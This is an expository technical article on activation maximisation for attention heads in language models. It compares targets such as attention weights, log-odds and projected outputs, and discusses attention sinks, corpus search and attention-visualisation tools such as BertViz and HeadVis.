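# Activation maximisation for attention heads in language models

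## What are activation maximisation and attention heads?

Activation maximisation is the search for an input that makes a chosen quantity inside a neural network as large as possible. The quantity may be the activation of a single artificial neuron, the average over a group of neurons, or something else the network computes. The resulting input is evidence of what that part of the network responds to, and researchers call the method feature visualisation when they use it to show this to people. The method began with networks that process images. It is harder to apply to language models, partly because text comes in separate pieces and partly because these models contain attention heads. An attention head is a component that, at each position in a text, weighs the positions up to that point and copies transformed information from them.

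### Maximising a neuron in an image model

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave the method its name. They worked with two early kinds of deep network, which they had trained on handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and on small patches of natural images (12 by 12). Write $\theta$ for the weights of the trained network, $x$ for an image laid out as a list of pixel values, and $h(\theta, x)$ for the activation of one unit. The input they wanted was

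$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(\theta, x),$$

the image of fixed length $\rho$ on which the unit's activation is highest. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and changes the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

The search starts from noise, with each pixel drawn at random between 0 and 1. The computer then calculates the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image, which gives how fast the activation would rise as each pixel gets brighter. It moves the pixels a small step along the gradient, rescales the image to the average vector length of the images in the dataset, and repeats until the activation hardly rises any more.

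The rescaling is needed because a unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. If $w \cdot x > 0$, making the image brighter always increases the activation, so without a limit on length there is no maximum. With the length fixed at $\rho$, the best image is $\rho w / \|w\|$, which is a picture of the unit's own weights. Deeper units have no such formula, so the image has to be found by gradient ascent. This can stop at a lower local maximum, so Erhan and colleagues ran it from nine different noise images per unit. Most of the runs ended in roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because nothing in the mathematics of a third-layer unit guarantees a single dominant maximum.

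Plain gradient ascent works less well on larger image classifiers. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that on GoogLeNet, a network trained to classify photographs, it produces an image full of noise and fine repetitive patterns. The neuron responds strongly to these patterns, but they do not occur in real pictures. The usual remedy is a regulariser, an added penalty or constraint that steers the search towards more natural images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had already introduced several because earlier images were hard to recognise.

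Olah and colleagues sorted the regularisers into three families. Some penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step, which suppresses fine noise but also discourages genuine edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can grow. The strongest use a second model that has learned what real images look like. These give the most photographic results, but make it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the second model.

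Searching existing photographs for those that excite the neuron most is at the far end of the same scale. These max-activating dataset examples are realistic because they are real photographs, but a photograph contains many things. If a neuron's top photographs all show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether the neuron responds to the dog or the grass. Optimisation can separate the two, because its objective favours adding grass only if grass raises the activation. The resulting pictures may still not be informative to a human viewer.

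### Why the procedure does not carry over to text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model receives each token as an index, which is a row number in a table with one vector per token. The vector in that row is the token's embedding.

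On images, activation maximisation raises the activation by changing pixel values in small steps, for example from 0.50 to 0.51. This doesn't work on tokens, because a token's index is a whole number and tokens with neighbouring indices, such as 500 and 501, may have nothing in common.

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes the obstacle more precisely. Looking up a row of a table is not differentiable, but multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else, gives the same row and is differentiable. So a gradient exists, with one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. But it is hard to use, because a short step along the gradient turns the one-hot vector into something like 0.98 of "cat" with traces of a thousand other tokens, and no text corresponds to that blend. Swapping one real token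 for another is a large change, and the gradient only describes what happens very close to the starting point.

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) treat a continuous input as a requirement of activation maximisation. To meet this requirement in BERT, an older language model, they let the entries of the one-hot vector take any value, so the result was no longer guaranteed to be a word.

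There are too many possible prompts to test them all. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) used prompts of 12 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary allows $50{,}257^{12}$ such prompts, about $2.6 \times 10^{56}$, and a machine testing a billion per second would need about $10^{40}$ years. Activation maximisation can still work in a much larger search space if it has a reliable gradient to follow, which text lacks. Erhan and colleagues used only gradients to handle 28-by-28 images, which have about $10^{1888}$ possible versions with 256 shades of grey.

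Thompson and colleagues said that feature visualisation had not worked for language models because their input space is discrete. Two years later, Cardoso and colleagues still called it underexplored in language models for the same reason, but they reported that a well-designed search over real tokens finds strongly activating prompts for one kind of target, the sparse autoencoder latents described below. Thompson and colleagues also point out that a prompt optimised for activation alone will be gibberish, because fluent language occupies only a small part of the space of prompts. This gibberish is the text counterpart of the noise in unregularised images.

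### How an attention head works

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a GPT-type language model as keeping one vector, called the residual stream, at each position of the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and every layer reads from it and adds something to it. The attention heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output. They are the components that move information from one position to another.

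Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation in full. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$, written as a row of $d$ numbers. (Models normalise this vector before the head reads it, a step left out here.) The head has four matrices of learned weights, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The first three produce a query, a key and a value at each position:

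$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

These are much shorter than the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 numbers as common sizes, against hundreds or even tens of thousands for the residual stream. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ combine into an attention score,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} \qquad \text{for } j \le i,$$

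where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Position $i$ is the query position, the one that attends, and $j$ is the key position, the one attended to. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask: a position can attend to itself and to what came before, never to later text, since the model's task is to predict that text. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

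$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The head output is the weighted sum of the values, which $W_O$ converts back to the size of the residual stream:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O.$$

The four matrices act only in pairs. With $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, the score becomes $x_i W_{QK} x_j^\top / \sqrt{d_k}$ and the output becomes $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$. The first pair, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the second, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues note that one can study the two separately. With the attention weights on a text held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream, so all of the head's nonlinearity is in how the attention weights are computed.

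A toy case makes the steps concrete. Take the text "Mary saw her", with one token per word, and a residual stream of three numbers that stand for "name", "verb" and "pronoun". Then $x_1 = (1,0,0)$ for "Mary", $x_2 = (0,1,0)$ for "saw" and $x_3 = (0,0,1)$ for "her". Let queries, keys and values be single numbers, so that $d_k = 1$ and the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ changes nothing, and choose

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\2\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix}1.5\\0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_V = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = (1,\,0,\,0).$$

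At "her" the query is 2. The keys at the three positions are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so multiplying each by the query gives scores of 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives attention weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The values are 2, 1 and 0, so their weighted sum is 0.844 × 2 + 0.114 × 1 = 1.80, and the head output is $(1.80, 0, 0)$. Adding this output to the residual stream changes the vector at "her" from $(0,0,1)$ to $(1.80, 0, 1)$. The vector now carries information about a name, which later layers can use.

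| Query position | Weight on "Mary" | Weight on "saw" | Weight on "her" | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 1 | masked | masked | (2, 0, 0) |
| "saw" | 0.5 | 0.5 | masked | (1.50, 0, 0) |
| "her" | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | (1.80, 0, 0) |

The other two rows show that a head cannot attend to nothing, because the softmax makes its weights add up to 1. "Mary" can attend only to itself. "Saw" has a query of 0, which matches nothing, so its attention splits evenly. Elhage and colleagues observed that when no token matches, trained heads often attend to a default position, called an attention sink, such as the first token, and that the value vector there is small, so little gets copied.

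Even this tiny head produces six scores, six attention weights and three output vectors on a text of three tokens, and a text of $n$ tokens produces $n(n+1)/2$ weights. A neuron at one place in an image model has a single activation, so it is clear what to maximise. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool built at Anthropic for inspecting heads, gives similar reasons why heads are harder to visualise than neurons: a head combines two circuits, acts across a whole text, and is of high rank, meaning that it handles many independent directions at once.

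### Latents, polysemanticity and three kinds of head

A part of a network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues showed that a GoogLeNet neuron responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Luger and colleagues describe an attention head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 with three separate behaviours.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a small extra network, trained to rebuild one of the model's activation vectors $x$ from a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In the notation of Cardoso and colleagues, the rebuilt vector is

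$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(W_{\text{enc}} x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ is an activation function that leaves most entries at zero. Each entry of the long list is a latent, tied to one learned direction in the model's activations and intended to have a single meaning. A latent has one activation value at each position, which makes it a more convenient target than a head.

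Three kinds of head have simple descriptions. From the last token of the text "Mary saw her. Mary", a previous-token head attends to the token just before, the full stop. A duplicate-token head attends to an earlier copy of the same token, the first "Mary". An induction head attends to the token after the earlier copy, "saw", and raises the probability that "saw" comes next.

To find inputs that strongly activate a head, researchers can search a corpus for the passages that activate it most, or write synthetic prompts that test for a suspected behaviour. They can also optimise an input, either by relaxing tokens into continuous vectors and following the gradient or by searching over prompts made of real tokens. Another method is to calculate from the head's weights which inputs activate it most.

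## Which quantity should be maximised for an attention head?

Researchers visualising an image model can maximise a neuron at one place in the image or a whole channel, which is the same neuron at every place. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*. There are many more options for an attention head, because a search needs a single number to maximise and a head has many attention scores, attention weights and output vectors. The choice determines which prompts the search finds, and most of the options have some maxima that reveal little about the head.

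As before, $i$ is the query position, $j$ the key position, $s_{ij}$ the score and $a_{ij}$ the attention weight. The projected value $f_j = v_j W_O$ is the vector that the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to position $j$. The head output is $h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} f_j$.

### The attention weight on one pair

The most direct target is the attention weight $a_{ij}$ for a chosen pair of positions. A prompt that maximises it shows which tokens are needed at $i$ and $j$, and in what context, for position $i$ to attend almost entirely to $j$.

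Some prompts reach the maximum trivially. Under the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so $a_{11} = 1$ for every text and every head. The second token can attend only to itself and the first. The query position must therefore be some way into the prompt, where it can attend to more keys.

An attention weight is a share of the head's attention, so a search can raise it by making the other keys match worse, without making the chosen key match any better. Image classifiers have the same problem. They compute a logit, or raw score, for each class, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximising a logit than by maximising a probability. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to raise a probability is often to reduce the evidence for the other classes, though Olah and colleagues allowed that the softmax may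 instead be hard to optimise through.

For heads, the arithmetic supports the second explanation as well. Take a query with three keys whose scores are 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the first score changes slightly and the others stay put, the first weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}(1 - a_{ij}),$$

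which is 0.17 here and never more than 0.25. Raising the first score to 6 gives a weight of 0.995 and a rate of only 0.005. Researchers call this flattening saturation. It also happens at the other end, when the chosen key gets almost no attention.

| First score (others 0) | Attention weight | Gradient $a(1-a)$ | Log-odds of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −6.69 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.168 | 1.31 |
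| 6 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 5.31 |

Saturation near 1 does little harm because the search has already succeeded by then, but saturation near 0 is worse. On a random starting prompt, the chosen key may well receive a weight of 0.001, and the gradient then barely indicates which changes would help.

Saturation also makes gradients a poor guide to changes as large as swapping a token. In the example, lowering the first score from 6 back to 2 reduces the weight by 0.208, but the gradient at 6 predicts a reduction of only 0.020. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) encountered this error in *AtP* when they used gradients to estimate how much each query and key in a model affects its answer. On Pythia-12B, an open language model, the estimate missed many queries and keys that mattered, apparently because their attention weights were saturated. They fixed most of this by recomputing the softmax exactly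 for each changed query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. The correction takes less compute than running the model two more times.

### Raw scores and log-odds

Maximising the score $s_{ij}$ directly avoids the softmax, so the target doesn't saturate. The score depends only on the residual stream at two positions, so its maximum shows which query and key match best in the QK circuit. A search can't inflate the score by making a residual stream vector longer, because the model normalises the vector before the head uses it.

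However, a high score does not necessarily produce a high attention weight. Adding the same constant $c$ to every score of a query multiplies all the exponentials by $e^c$, which cancels in the softmax. Scores of 12, 10 and 10 therefore give exactly the same weights as 2, 0 and 0, even though the highest score is six times larger. A search can easily inflate scores in this way if all the keys in a prompt share a component, because a query that points along it raises every score together.

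The raw score also doesn't show which keys take priority over others. Luger and colleagues point out that if a head gives one kind of key, A, higher scores than another kind, B, it will attend to B only when the text contains no A, and that studying one query-key pair at a time will not reveal this. A search for a high score on B would find B but would not show that A displaces it.

Subtracting the combined strength of the competitors deals with the constant. Define

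$$\ell_{ij} = s_{ij} - \log \sum_{m \le i,\; m \ne j} e^{s_{im}}.$$

The second term is the log-sum-exp of the competing scores, a smooth version of their maximum. A constant added to every score raises both terms equally and drops out. Since $a_{ij}$ is $e^{s_{ij}}$ divided by the sum over all keys, and $1 - a_{ij}$ is the competitors' sum divided by the same total, it follows that

$$\ell_{ij} = \log \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{ij}},$$

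the log-odds of the attention weight. In the example it is $2 - \log 2 = 1.31$, and it rises by exactly 4 when the first score rises by 4. Its gradient with respect to $s_{ij}$ is always 1. With respect to a competing score $s_{im}$ it is $-a_{im}/(1-a_{ij})$, so the pressure to reduce competition falls mainly on the strongest rival.

The log-odds increase whenever the attention weight increases, so for a fixed pair of positions the same prompts maximise both. Maximising the log-odds instead of the weight makes the search easier but doesn't remove any of the uninteresting maxima. The first position can attend only to itself, so its log-odds are infinite. At later positions, a search can still increase the log-odds by lowering the attention scores of the other positions. Changing only the tokens at $i$ and $j$ largely prevents this, but the result then depends on the tokens held fixed.

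Some evidence also suggests that the change may not help much. Olah and colleagues tried a log-sum-exp version of the class probability for images and found it no better than the raw probability. This result may not carry over to attention heads, because many heads put nearly all their attention on one token before the search begins, whereas a classifier that starts from noise does not necessarily start with a saturated softmax.

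### Attention sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, cites a finding that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink only if it gets high attention and carries little information. Punctuation and other tokens with little meaning can also become sinks.

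Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common attention sinks are. For each head, they averaged the attention to the first token from all positions in a 64-token text, and counted the head as having a sink if the average exceeded 0.3. They also did this count on sequences of random vocabulary tokens and on sequences of a single repeated token.

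| Model | Heads with a sink, natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The column for random tokens matters for activation maximisation because prompts optimised without regard to fluency look more like random tokens than like prose, so they will have sinks too. If a search may choose the key position freely, it can settle on the first one and get a high attention weight in nearly any head with nearly any text. Maximising the raw score instead does not prevent this. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B the first token's key is shorter than other keys but points in almost the same direction as the queries, which is enough to give it by far the highest score. The sinks vanish on repeated tokens in Mistral and LLaMA because identical tokens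 then have identical vectors at every position, so the first no longer stands out.

The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant. Gu and colleagues supported this by training models of up to a billion parameters with a sigmoid in place of the softmax, so that the weights no longer had to add up to a fixed total, and found that no sinks appeared. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep the vectors at different positions from mixing too much as they pass through the layers.

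*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) puts a number on how small the values at sinks are: in five open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the value vector at the sink was 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. What this does to the output follows from the triangle inequality, which *One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies to attention:

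$$\lVert h_i \rVert \le \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} \lVert f_j \rVert.$$

A head that puts most of its weight on short vectors can only write a short vector, so the residual stream hardly changes. Suppose the projected values in the example have lengths 0.1, 2 and 2. With scores of 2, 0 and 0, the three tokens contribute vectors of length 0.079, 0.213 and 0.213, so the head output can be at most 0.50 long. The first token contributes the least, although it gets over seven times the attention of either of the others. Raising its score to 6 brings its weight close to the maximum but lowers the bound on the output to 0.11. Maximising the first token's attention weight would therefore move this prompt in the opposite direction from maximising the head output.

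Cunningham and Cirone (2026) dispute that sinks are idle. In *Contribution Weights*, they found that in Llama-3.1-8B the projected value of the first token (the sink) points slightly away from those of other tokens (a cosine similarity of about −0.2), while the other tokens' values point slightly towards one another (about +0.2). The sink therefore cancels part of the combined contribution from weak attention to many other tokens. When they shrank the sink's value towards zero, the model predicted text steadily worse, which suggests that the sink is more than a place to leave unused attention.

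They also give an approximate formula for the length of the output when a share $\alpha$ of the attention goes to the sink:

$$\lVert h_i \rVert \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 \lVert f_1 \rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the average length of the other projected values and $\gamma$ is their average dot product with the sink's. When $\gamma$ is negative, the output can be shortest when the sink's share of attention is below 1. The effect is modest with typical numbers. If the sink's projected value is 0.3 times as long as the others and its cosine with them is −0.2, the formula gives a minimum at a share of about 0.88, where the output is 11% shorter than at full attention to the sink.

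The simplest precaution when choosing a target is to exclude the first position as a key. Excluding every heavily attended token would go too far, however. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a sink with a large value vector can dominate the head's output at many positions, so the norm of a token's value vector needs checking before the token is excluded.

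### The weighted value of one token

A target can include this check directly. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed judging each token by the length of the vector it supplies to the sum,

$$\lVert a_{ij} f_j \rVert = a_{ij} \lVert f_j \rVert,$$

instead of by its weight. They used it to analyse existing text in BERT. Earlier work had found BERT's heads attending heavily to separators, special tokens that mark where one passage ends, and to punctuation. Measured by weighted values, these tokens contributed little. Their weights and value lengths tended to cancel: for separators the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, against −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also gave common words shorter values than rare ones, although it did not attend to them any less.

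Maximising $\lVert a_{ij} f_j \rVert$ would reveal tokens that the head both attends to and takes a lot from. An attention sink no longer satisfies this target. Including value length makes less difference for ordinary tokens, since value lengths in BERT's heads typically stayed within about 22% of the head's average. A token with a very long value and a middling weight trivially maximises the target, but it is more informative about the OV circuit than about where the head attends. At the first position, where the weight is 1, the target reduces to the length of that token's value.

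Length also ignores direction. Two tokens may supply long vectors that point opposite ways, so that neither has much effect on the sum. Cunningham and Cirone therefore measure how much of the output each token accounts for along the output's own direction:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\, f_j \cdot h_i}{\lVert h_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert f_j \rVert}{\lVert h_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(f_j, h_i).$$

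These contribution weights sum to 1 across the tokens, and a token whose contribution points against the output gets a negative weight. One variant measures each token against the combined output of all heads in the layer. With this variant in Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in the contributions of tokens after the first. Multiplying them by value length raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%, so direction mattered more than length. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8%.

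A contribution is by definition the product of the three factors, so these percentages can't show that it is the right thing to measure. A second experiment gives better evidence. Cunningham and Cirone ranked the tokens in a text by each measure, set the values of the top tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. In all four models they tried, zeroing the top tokens by contribution weight harmed predictions most. They left sinks out of the main comparison because removing them does disproportionate harm.

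A measure that works well on given text can still be a bad one to maximise. Contribution weights have $\lVert h_i \rVert^2$ in the denominator, so a search can drive them up by making the tokens' weighted values cancel. If two projected values are 1 and −1 along some line and get weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the output is 0.02 and the first token's contribution is 25.5. The prompt would score very highly even though the head's output was close to zero. Maximising $a_{ij} \lVert f_j \rVert$ or a projection of the output avoids this, because neither involves the division.

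### The output and its directions

Maximising the length of the whole output, $\lVert h_i \rVert$, doesn't require choosing a key position. The maximising prompt is one on which the head changes the residual stream as much as it can, but this can happen without any interesting attention. The attention weights add up to 1, so by the triangle inequality the output is never longer than the longest projected value in the prompt. A head reaches this limit when all of its attention goes to the longest value, or when every position has the same value.

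In the second, trivial case, the input repeats a single token. In the first layer of a model such as LLaMA3, which puts position information into queries and keys instead of the residual stream, all the projected values are then equal, so any attention pattern gives the same output. The search finds the token with the longest value vector, which gives no information about the QK circuit. Repetition works less well in later layers, because the repeated tokens all take on the vectors of a first token, and those have short value vectors from early on in the model.

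The length also doesn't distinguish what the head writes. Two prompts may have outputs of equal length that push the model towards entirely different next tokens. Choosing a direction $u$ in the residual stream and maximising

$$h_i \cdot u = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, (f_j \cdot u)$$

makes the question specific. If $u$ is the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of "saw", the target is the head's direct contribution to that logit, apart from the model's final normalisation. Elhage and colleagues trace the same path when they multiply the OV circuit by the model's embedding and output tables to see how attending to one token changes the logits of all the others. The maximum would show which attended token makes the head promote "saw", and in what context.

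For a head that copies tokens, maximising the logit of "saw" may produce a prompt full of "saw". This correctly identifies copying, but an induction head and a duplicate-token head could both give the same result. The added constant is also a problem again with logits, since raising every token's logit equally leaves the prediction unchanged. Subtracting the average logit, or the logit of one alternative token, fixes this.

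The direction can also be the one that a sparse autoencoder uses to detect a latent, and some researchers train such autoencoders on attention outputs. An inactive latent gives no gradient, so the search should maximise the latent's value before the activation function. If the autoencoder takes as input a vector to which many heads contribute, maximising the latent can increase another head's contribution, whereas $h_i \cdot u$ measures only the contribution of the head under study.

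Targets based on the output still pass through the softmax. With the values held fixed,

$$\frac{\partial (h_i \cdot u)}{\partial s_{ij}} = a_{ij}\,(f_j \cdot u - h_i \cdot u),$$

which is close to zero when the key has little attention, and also when its value resembles the output the head already has. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) gives a case of this with two positions that have the same value. Suppressing the score of either one leaves the output unchanged, because the softmax shifts the attention to the other. Only suppressing both has an effect. A prompt with two copies of a useful token can therefore make each copy's score look irrelevant.

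We could also treat each coordinate of a query, key or value like a neuron. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) tried this in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, on models that apply attention to patches of an image. They got noisy patterns that looked much alike in early and late layers, while neurons in the feed-forward layers of the same models gave recognisable pictures. They attributed the failure to too many concepts sharing too few coordinates. Another reason is that a single query or key coordinate has no special role in a head of the basic form described earlier, because rotating all queries and keys by the same matrix changes every coordinate but leaves every dot product, and so every score, unchanged.

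### One position, the last position or all of them

Most of these targets still need a query position. Maximising at the last position lets every token in the prompt affect the target. At an earlier position, the causal mask blocks any effect from later tokens, so the search has no signal for choosing them and they can be left out. With the query at the last position, the natural key position for a previous-token head is the second-to-last. For an induction head, the key position depends on where the query token appeared earlier, so a researcher has to fix that location in advance or update the key position as the prompt changes.

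For images, summing over positions is the normal choice. Ghiasi and colleagues maximised

$$\sum_p A_{l,p,k},$$

the sum over all patches $p$ of coordinate $k$ in layer $l$. This works because a feature can appear anywhere in an image and means much the same wherever it appears. The corresponding sum for a head is useless if it covers every pair: the weights at each query position add up to 1, so on a text of $n$ tokens they add up to $n$, whatever the text.

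A sum therefore has to single out some pairs. With $S$ as the set of pairs that fit a rule, the average is

$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(i,j) \in S} a_{ij}.$$

If the rule is "attend to the previous token", $S$ contains every pair $(i, i-1)$ from the second position onwards. The induction score has the same form, but $S$ contains the pairs that an induction head should attend to. A high average shows that the head follows the rule throughout a text, which attention at a single position cannot show.

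Such averages are safer for comparing heads on a fixed text than for optimising the text. On a prompt of two tokens, the average for the previous-token rule is just the weight of the second token on the first, so any head with an attention sink on the first token scores well. If the rule depends on the tokens, the search can also change $S$, so a prompt with one easy match may score higher than a prompt with twenty ordinary ones. For a rule that adds up attention to all earlier copies of the current token, one token repeated 12 times gives a high score even to a head that always spreads its attention evenly, because 11/12 of the last position's weight falls on earlier copies.

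Averaging also makes the choice between weights and log-odds matter. A weight can't exceed 1, so a high average requires many pairs with high weights, but log-odds have no upper limit, so one extreme pair can make up for many low ones.

| Target | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | $a_{ij}$ | What makes position $i$ attend almost only to position $j$? |
| Raw score | $s_{ij}$ | Which query and key match best, leaving competition aside? |
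| Log-odds of the weight | $s_{ij} - \log \sum_{m \ne j} e^{s_{im}}$ | By how much does the chosen key beat all the others together? |
| Weighted value | $a_{ij} \lVert f_j \rVert$ | Which token supplies the longest vector to the head output? |
| Length of the output | $\lVert h_i \rVert$ | On which prompt does the head write most to the residual stream? |
| Projection of the output | $h_i \cdot u$ | What makes the head promote a particular token or latent? |
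| Pattern statistic | average of $a_{ij}$ over pairs that fit a rule | How consistently does the head follow a suspected rule? |

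## What do the dataset passages that most activate a head show?

The simplest way to find inputs that make a chosen target large is to search existing text. This search needs no gradient, so it works even though tokens are discrete, and it finds only real passages. A researcher then reads the passages that activate the head most and looks for what they have in common. A pattern is often easy to see, but it is harder to establish that it describes the head, because the list of passages depends on the corpus and the head reads the residual stream, which contains more than the visible tokens.

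### Searching a corpus

The computer divides a corpus into passages and runs the model on each one. It calculates the target at every position, or for every pair of positions, and reduces the results to one score per passage, usually the highest value. If the target is the attention weight, and the first position doesn't count as a key because it is so often an attention sink, the score of a passage $t$ is

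$$S(t) = \max_{2 \le j \le i} a_{ij}(t).$$

The computer keeps the passages with the highest scores, plus random samples from lower ranges, such as 0.4 to 0.5. A viewer displays each passage with the head's attention pattern, which is the full table of its attention weights on that passage.

Storing every weight would take too much space. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a sentence of 33 tokens gives each of them 561 attention weights, or 80,784 in all. TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, lets researchers attach a function called a hook to any quantity inside the model. The hook can compute the score while the model runs, so the weights don't have to be kept in memory. *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* suggests using hooks this way to find the text that most activates a neuron.

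Attention weights are a poor way to rank passages for heads that often attend to a single token, because thousands of passages may score above 0.99 and the order among them means little. Switching to log-odds spreads the scores out but leaves the order unchanged. Ranking by the weighted value $a_{ij} \lVert f_j \rVert$ changes the order by favouring passages in which the head also writes a long vector.

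A high attention weight also doesn't show that the attention mattered to the model's prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes 2019 experiments in which very different attention patterns led to identical predictions and removing highly attended tokens often had little effect. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that people can deliberately manipulate explanations drawn from attention patterns. The top passages are therefore evidence of where a head attends, but showing what the attention does for the model takes another experiment.

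### Attention viewers from 2019 to 2023

Early viewers displayed attention on a sentence that the user typed in. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, which has three views. One draws lines from each token to the tokens it attends to, with heavier lines for higher weights. Another shows thumbnails of every head's pattern at once, 384 of them for the larger version of BERT. The most detailed view multiplies the query and key coordinate by coordinate to show which coordinates produce the attention score.

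Vig used BertViz to find heads in GPT-2 that pick out list items, verbs and acronyms. In another GPT-2 head, attention faded steadily with distance, and he traced this to a few coordinates. He also gave the model the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by a pronoun, and found a head in which "She" attended strongly to "nurse", while "He" attended more to "doctor". BertViz shows one input at a time, so the user has to check by hand whether a pattern holds for other inputs.

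With *exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019), the user selects a token and one or more heads, and the tool searches an annotated corpus for the 50 tokens where those heads compute the most similar weighted sums of values. This retrieves passages that resemble the user's sentence, which need not be the passages that activate the heads most. With *The Wizard of Oz* as the corpus, one BERT head attended to the following word in all 50 matches. In another search, the heads of one layer taken together attended to a verb's direct object in 18 of 50 matches, although no single head specialised in direct objects.

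CircuitsVis displays each head's attention as a grid, with query positions down one side and key positions along the other. Users can hover over a token or a head to see its weights. Alan Cooney developed it from PySvelte, an earlier Anthropic library, and its code repository dates from November 2022, according to ecosyste.ms.

In *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) projected each head's queries and keys from 200 sentences, about 10,000 vectors, onto a single scatter plot. They wanted each query to lie close to the keys it attends to, so they adjusted the vectors in two ways that leave the attention weights unchanged. They shifted every key by the same vector, which only adds a constant to all of a query's scores, and they multiplied the queries by a constant while dividing the keys by it, which preserves every dot product. After these adjustments, distance and dot product had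 an average rank correlation of −0.94 in BERT and −0.79 in GPT-2.

In these plots, BERT heads that attend to a neighbouring token form spirals or small clumps, while heads whose queries and keys overlap heavily tend to attend from a token to itself or to other copies of it. Yeh and colleagues also found that the shapes were mostly the same across datasets. One exception was a layered shape in some later BERT heads, which appeared only on a dataset of sentence pairs.

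### How HeadVis works

Luger and colleagues released HeadVis in May 2026. It combines a search for the examples that most activate a head with tools for finding out why the head attends where it does. They demonstrated it on four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 and published the code and a version covering every head of the open model Gemma 3 1B.

The user starts from a scatter plot with one point per head. Each axis can show the layer or a measurement such as the induction score on ordinary text. Heads at the extremes of a measurement often have a describable behaviour, so the plot is a quick way to choose a head to examine.

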